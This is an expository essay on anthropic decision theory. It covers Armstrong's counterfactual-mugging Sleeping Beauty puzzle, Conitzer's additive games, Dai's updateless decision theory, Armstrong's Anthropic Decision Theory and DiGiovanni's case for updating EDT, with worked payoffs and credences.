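Vincent Conitzer's theorem in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* does not need randomising, but it applies only to what he calls additive games. In these games, the player's acts never affect how many times she wakes or what she knows when she does. Each act must also change her total payoff by the same amount whatever she does at other awakenings. Armstrong's puzzle breaks the first condition because only a payer is asked twice. It also breaks the second, since paying on the first day costs £150 if she refuses on the second and £250 if she pays again.

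The puzzle becomes additive if Omega asks on both tails days, whatever the player answers, and gives her £25 for each refusal. The policy of paying is still worth £30 and the policy of refusing £25, but paying instead of refusing now always gains £260 in the simulation and always costs £125 on a real day. A thirder who follows CDT gains (£260 − £125 − £125)/3 = £3.33 by paying, whatever she expects to do at other times, so she pays and the instability disappears.

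Conitzer's example of three awakenings shows what can go wrong when the payoff from one choice depends on the others. Beauty wakes on three days, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it every time. If she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, pressing Right today gains her $100 whichever button that is, so under CDT she always presses Right and ends up with $100 instead of $200. Halfers and thirders agree about her credences, so her credences don't explain the loss. Randomising helps here too, since pressing Right about 15% of the time is stable and has an expected payoff of about $221, but always pressing Right is also stable.

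The halfer who follows CDT chose correctly in Armstrong's puzzle, but this was partly luck. She gives the two tails days a combined credence of 1/2 and counts one payment at a time, so she underestimates the cost of paying. Suppose that Omega still offers the £260 prize but asks for £150 on each tails day, whatever she answers, and gives refusers nothing. Always paying then loses £20 on average. The halfer values a single payment at 1/2 × £260 − 1/2 × £150 = £55 and pays every time. The thirder values it at (£260 − £150 − £150)/3 = −£13.33 and refuses.

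The halfer makes the same error when driving. At p = 2/3, her credence that she is at the first exit is 2/3, while a thirder's is 3/5, so she prefers to continue. Under CDT, her choice is stable only at p ≈ 0.74, which is worth about 1.316 per trip, compared with 1.333 at p = 2/3.

### Might the player be the simulation?

All four results for Armstrong's puzzle assume that the player gives some credence to being Omega's simulation. One commenter on his post objected that there may be no "simulated you". Omega could work out her answer without creating anyone who wonders whether to pay. In that case, a player who hears the request knows that the coin landed tails. She then refuses in all four cases, because under EDT paying leaves her £250 worse off than refusing, and under CDT she gains by refusing whatever she expects to do on the other day.

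Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction even if it isn't a literal simulation, because whether someone should identify with a thing might depend only on how it behaves or functions. Omega's prediction always matches her answer, so she could treat it as an exact copy of herself. The suggestion is controversial, because a predictor might read her answer from her DNA, and nothing in that process resembles a person making a choice. Tewolde and colleagues study cases where this doubt doesn't arise because the simulation certainly exists, such as an AI system that cannot tell whether it is in a simulated safety test or the real world.

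When a prediction depends less directly on the player's policy, Cooper and colleagues look for simulations that would produce the same dependence. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time, the player can suppose that it simulates her half the time and otherwise guesses at random. They also have a method without simulations, which weights the possibility of being the prediction by how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in her policy. When Omega allows randomising, the chance of a "pay" prediction rises exactly as fast as p, so she can give the prediction the same weight as a real copy. This makes p = 0.55 stable without a simulated person. Because the method allows many sets of weights for the same problem, these credences are hard to see as a neutral estimate of where she is. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would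 justify good policies.

The method works only if the prediction changes smoothly with the policy, and Omega's ban makes it jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that the method has no general repair. For some problems with such jumps, the best policy is unstable under CDT for every theory of credence that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that cannot arise under the policy. Armstrong's puzzle is not one of these problems, since a halfer who treats the prediction as a copy of herself settles on paying.

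## Choosing by policy and Anthropic Decision Theory

Suppose again that the player is certain she isn't Omega's simulation. Once Omega asks, she knows the coin landed tails, so paying only loses her money, whatever credence she gives to each day.

Updateless reasoning still recommends paying. It means choosing the policy with the highest value from the standpoint before any observation, and then carrying it out whatever one observes. From that standpoint paying is worth £30 and refusing £25. The argument has three premises:

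1. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth more than the policy of refusing.
2. A player who could bind herself at that point should therefore bind herself to pay.
3. When Omega asks, she should do what she should have bound herself to do, even if she never had the chance.

The first premise is arithmetic, given that every pound matters equally to her, and few people dispute the second. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that even followers of CDT and EDT would see the value of agreeing beforehand. The disagreement is about the third premise.

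### Wei Dai's updateless theory

About four and a half months after Armstrong posted his puzzle, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described an agent designed to act on the third premise. The agent is a program, S, that takes all its memories and observations as an input, X, and returns a decision, Y. It has a list of programs that might describe the world, and preferences about how each of them runs. For each possible Y, S estimates how these programs would run if it returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

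S does not set a world's probability to zero when that world conflicts with X. If nothing in a world depends on what S returns on X, that world adds the same amount to the value of every output and so doesn't affect the choice. But a world in which a predictor has calculated S's answer to X does depend on the output, so it can still affect the choice. In Dai's version of Nesov's mugging, the agent starts with $100. Paying leaves it with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

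An agent like this can still learn from experience. In Dai's second example, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn, and a logarithmic rule scores the predictions. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, so after one red ball that probability falls from 1/2 to 4/9. Ordinary updating recommends the same thing, because a prediction made after one sequence of draws affects the score only where that sequence occurs. The two methods diverge when an answer given in one situation changes the payoff in another.

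In Armstrong's puzzle, the world calls S twice with the same input on tails, because the drug makes the two days indistinguishable. On heads, the world contains Omega's prediction of S's output for that input. The output "pay" therefore brings £260 on heads and costs £200 on tails, and S can compare outputs without assigning credences to which day it is or whether it is a simulation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) illustrates the idea with Sleeping Beauty, who can act as all her copies at once until she learns which day it is.

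Dai's agent chose an output separately for each input, and Dai revised this in 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version formally. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every function f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of outcome E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It picks the best function, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when X arrives. The revision helps agents who receive different inputs and need to coordinate. It makes no difference in Armstrong's puzzle, where the player only ever has one input.

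### Does a policy bind without a commitment?

Dai's design shows that an agent could follow the third premise, but not that a person should. A comment under Dai's post offers one justification, the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Given unlimited time, the creator would write a table listing the best output for every input, and the agent looks up the output for the input it receives. A programmer who expected muggings would want the output for Omega's request to be "pay". But this agent pays because someone else committed it in advance, so the rule gives no reason to pay to a player whom nobody has committed.

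*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. This would cover deals that nobody has yet described to them. There would also be no need to argue that paying is rational at the moment of the request, since a person could pay out of loyalty to her past self. The essay names Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, "do as you would have bound yourself to do", as the most similar academic theory. This is sound practical advice if people can bind themselves by deciding to, but it doesn't help a player who first thinks about the matter when Omega is standing in front of her and the coin has landed.

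Another defence is that people who follow the third premise end up richer on average. Schwarz rejects this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's. Schwarz holds that if both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with a million.

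The philosopher Will MacAskill's Bomb problem puts a player in the same position as the mugged player but with more at stake, which makes the third premise much harder to accept. In the *Reframing* essay's version, the player sees a live bomb in the left box, and the right box would cover her living room in glitter. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right box on seeing it, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box looks excellent, since it saves hours of cleaning at a negligible risk of death. Functional decision theory therefore recommends the left box even to someone who can see that it will kill her.

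DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues against the premise. An agent chooses among the acts available to her, and a commitment matters because it removes some of them. A player who made no commitment can still refuse. She is deciding after the toss, and the world where the coin landed heads does not exist, so DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if it might. DiGiovanni concedes that this won't persuade someone who treats the third premise as a basic principle.

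That concession seems right, and it applies in the other direction too. Paying has a £5 advantage only if the average includes heads, and whether to include heads is the point in dispute. Intuitions about particular cases may not settle it either. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, compares people who rely on such intuitions to a gambler who feels that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and then picks probabilities that make it profitable. A feeling that one should do something may help to uncover reasons, but it is not a reason. If so, horror at the Bomb case doesn't refute the third premise, and a feeling that one ought to pay Omega doesn't support it.

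### Anthropic Decision Theory

Armstrong released his own policy-level theory, Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT), in a paper in October 2011, more than two years after his puzzle. He presented the theory in a series of LessWrong posts that November and revised the paper in September 2017. He calls ADT the anthropic version of the more general updateless theory, which explicitly links it to Dai's idea. The paper doesn't mention *Sleeping Beauty gets counterfactually mugged*, and the puzzle and the theory are better described as sharing a theme than as stages of one project.

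ADT determines what Beauty should do from the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, her preferences, and up to three principles. She doesn't need to work out which awakening she is probably in.

The first is anthropic diachronic consistency, where "diachronic" means "over time". An agent can commit herself to a future decision if her future self will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. She might leave money in escrow, make a public promise, or resolve to be consistent. Beauty can commit her Monday and Tuesday selves on Sunday, but she cannot commit her Tuesday self on Monday because she will have forgotten the commitment by Tuesday.

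In *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, one of the 2011 posts, Armstrong worded this principle differently, saying that an earlier self with the same knowledge and preferences would never give up anything of value to change a later self's decision. A commenter objected that the later self knows more. If Beauty rolls a die at each awakening, her chance of seeing a six at least once is 1/6 if she wakes once and 11/36 if she wakes twice, so seeing a six favours tails. In reply, someone proposed applying the principle to the mapping from information to decision instead. This makes the principle one about policies, and it answers the objection because the mapping already specifies what she does after each roll.

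The second principle, irrelevant outside details, covers people who have no earlier self to commit them. If two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents make the same decisions in both, however each problem came about. Armstrong applies this to the incubator variant, in which a machine creates one Beauty on heads and two on tails, and no Beauty exists on Sunday. To motivate the principle, he imagines giving Beauty another potion that erases her memories from before Monday, then offering to sell them back. She shouldn't buy them, because they contain nothing relevant to her choice.

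The third principle, irrelevant inside details, applies to identical copies who want different things. Because the copies reason identically, their decisions are linked, and one cannot accept an offer that another rejects. Under this principle, agents make the same decisions in two problems if both problems allow the same linked decisions and give each agent the same utilities. A follower of CDT could object that this assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that even a CDT follower would want others, including her own future copies, to obey the principle.

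The earlier coupon pays £1 on tails and costs £x at each awakening. On Sunday, a total utilitarian Beauty, who adds up her copies' gains, commits to buying at any price below 67p. An average utilitarian Beauty commits to buying below 50p. If her average also includes N people outside the experiment, her cutoff becomes £2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N), which is about 65p for ten outsiders and approaches 67p as N grows. Under SSA, Beauty's credence similarly depends on whom she counts as an observer, and Armstrong sees a close analogy between this and the average utilitarian's dependence on whom she includes in her average.

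Selfish Beauties are harder to define, because even a selfish person cares about some future version of herself. Armstrong names the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she places no value on a heads world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty ignores Snow White when both exist, but on heads she values whichever of them exists, since that person is psychologically identical to her.

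| Outcome and probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

The physically selfish Beauty's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's, and the psychologically selfish Beauty's equals the average utilitarian's. Under the third principle, each selfish Beauty therefore has the same price as her counterpart. Armstrong doubts that this kind of selfishness is stable, since agents who can redefine what counts as selfish will have a motive to do so.

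These principles assume identical agents. To extend ADT to other agents, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents believing it makes it true. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because copies who believe it still reason in the same way and so decide alike. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

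Suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. Two total-minded Beauties may then value the coupon differently, but they can still adopt the linking that they will decide alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, they might decide differently even if both believed they would decide alike. When agents' interests conflict, several linkings may be possible, and each agent may prefer a different one. ADT then needs a method for dividing the gains, but Armstrong doesn't specify one.

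### ADT and the mugged Beauty

Armstrong's paper does not work through the 2009 puzzle, so the following application is not his. If Omega explains the deal to the player the day before it first asks her for money, diachronic consistency is enough to justify paying. She and her later selves all want as much money as possible in total. The drug erases her memory of only the day she takes it, so she remembers her commitment at both requests.

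If she first hears of the deal when Omega asks, she has no earlier commitment to keep. The principle of irrelevant outside details could still imply that she should choose as if she had made one, since the payoffs and probabilities are the same whether or not an earlier self considered them. On this reading, the principle plays the same role as the third premise, and DiGiovanni's objection also applies to it. If a commitment makes refusing impossible, a bound player and an unbound one do not face identical choices, so the principle does not apply to them. It applies only if the bound player could still refuse but keeps her word.

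ADT doesn't use anthropic probabilities, but that doesn't justify paying either. The mugged player knows how the coin landed, unlike Beauty when she buys a coupon, and Armstrong says that the usual rules for updating still apply under ADT. A player who first updated on tails and then maximised her expected money would refuse to pay. She pays only if her policy is fixed from the standpoint she had before learning the result.

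What if her first-day self doesn't care about her second-day self? Diachronic consistency no longer applies, because the two have different preferences, and irrelevant inside details has to take over. Assume that heads leaves one self, who collects the prize, and that tails leaves two, of whom the first receives any compensation. Assume also that a selfish Beauty is equally likely to be either of the two. From the standpoint before the toss, the values are as follows:

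| Type of Beauty | Paying | Refusing | Prize above which she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | £30 | £25 | £250 |
| Average utilitarian | £80 | £12.50 | £125 |
| Physically selfish | £15 | £12.50 | £250 |
| Psychologically selfish | £80 | £12.50 | £125 |

All four Beauties pay. The psychologically selfish Beauty is more willing to pay because she doesn't care about the other day and so ignores the second £100. She would pay even for a prize of £130, although her two selves together would then do far better by refusing. A Beauty who also didn't care about the heads outcome would refuse however large the prize.

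### Must credences fit a decision rule?

Dutch book arguments do not settle the choice between SSA and SIA, and Armstrong considers this one of the strongest signs that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. Other writers still use probabilities but choose between SSA and SIA by the decisions each leads to. DiGiovanni objects mainly to this second approach, arguing that credences should be based on evidence and that a bad result from combining a credence with a decision rule is no reason to change the credence.

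The usual target is the thirder who follows EDT. In a Dutch book adapted from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. On waking, she gives tails 2/3 and counts the winnings of both awakenings, so she values the second offer at

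1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 ≈ $1.67.

She takes both and loses $2 however the coin lands. DiGiovanni replies that if she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then on waking she has good evidence for tails, and the second bet is a good one given her beliefs. By the same reasoning, a thirder who follows EDT can commit to paying in Armstrong's puzzle if she has the chance to commit, and refuse to pay if she doesn't.

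DiGiovanni adds that fitting credences to a decision rule would make beliefs about the world depend on unrelated matters. A person unsure between CDT and EDT would have to adjust how far she updates to match her uncertainty, and the right adjustment would also depend on how selfish she was. Nor does refusing to update always protect her. Suppose that ten people enter a room and someone tosses a coin. On heads one person, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone who still gives heads 1/2 after seeing her jacket, and who cares only about her own money, values the deal at $2. Before the jackets came out, a policy of accepting would have been worth

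1/2 × 1/10 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = −$0.25

to each person.

A comment under Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* draws the opposite lesson from a similar failure. Conitzer showed that agents who follow EDT with SSA can also be Dutch-booked, and the commenter concludes that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on empirical evidence, which leads back to a theory like Dai's.

One of DiGiovanni's critics in the comments compared the thirder who follows EDT to a painter with two recipes for purple, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but following both adds too much red. Likewise, the thirder who follows EDT counts the second awakening twice, as with the 80p coupon. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a rule about belief and EDT a rule about choice, so they are not two recipes for the same thing. The critic is right about the arithmetic,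 but the analogy assumes that the aim is to do well as judged from Sunday, which DiGiovanni denies. It also doesn't show which of the two rules is mistaken.

Another commenter argued that agents have reason to modify themselves to be updateless if they expect their later selves to update and then act against the preferences they have now. Most future agents would then descend from agents who had done this, and the commenter found it strange that updating would be so rare if it were the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, whereas DiGiovanni has no such predecessor.

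The commenter then asked which starting beliefs an updateless person should use. Someone who resolves today to become updateless could equally act as if they had made that resolution at fifteen, with the beliefs they held then. The question is a difficulty for both sides. In Armstrong's puzzle, the obvious starting point is just before the toss, and a player who fixes her policy then pays, while one who fixes it just after learning of tails refuses. Defending the third premise requires a reason to prefer the earlier moment. Higher average winnings don't provide one, because the average depends on the moment chosen.

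### Armstrong's later view of anthropic probabilities

Armstrong later became more willing to use anthropic probabilities. In *Non-poisonous cake*, posted by July 2021, a coin is equally likely to be fair, biased to heads or biased to tails. Someone eats a cake, uncovers the coin and sees tails. If the biased coins land tails with probability 1/4 and 3/4, the three possibilities now have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and the chance of tails on the next toss is 7/12. The person then learns that the cake would have been poisonous had the coin landed heads. Armstrong argues that this doesn't change the probabilities, because surviving the cake is the same kind of evidence as seeing the coin. If many people went through the experiment, about 7/12 of the survivors would see tails on the second toss.

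He limits this conclusion to cases without exact duplicates. When a commenter asked whether he now thought SIA was simply true, he answered "More SIAish for conventional anthropic problems", and said that other theories suited more specific questions and problems with duplicates. *Anthropics over-simplified* likewise describes different anthropic probabilities as answers to different questions. He therefore came to accept anthropic probabilities for many purposes without endorsing one rule for all of them. In both Sleeping Beauty and the 2009 puzzle, the player cannot tell the awakenings apart, so they remain among the cases he set aside.
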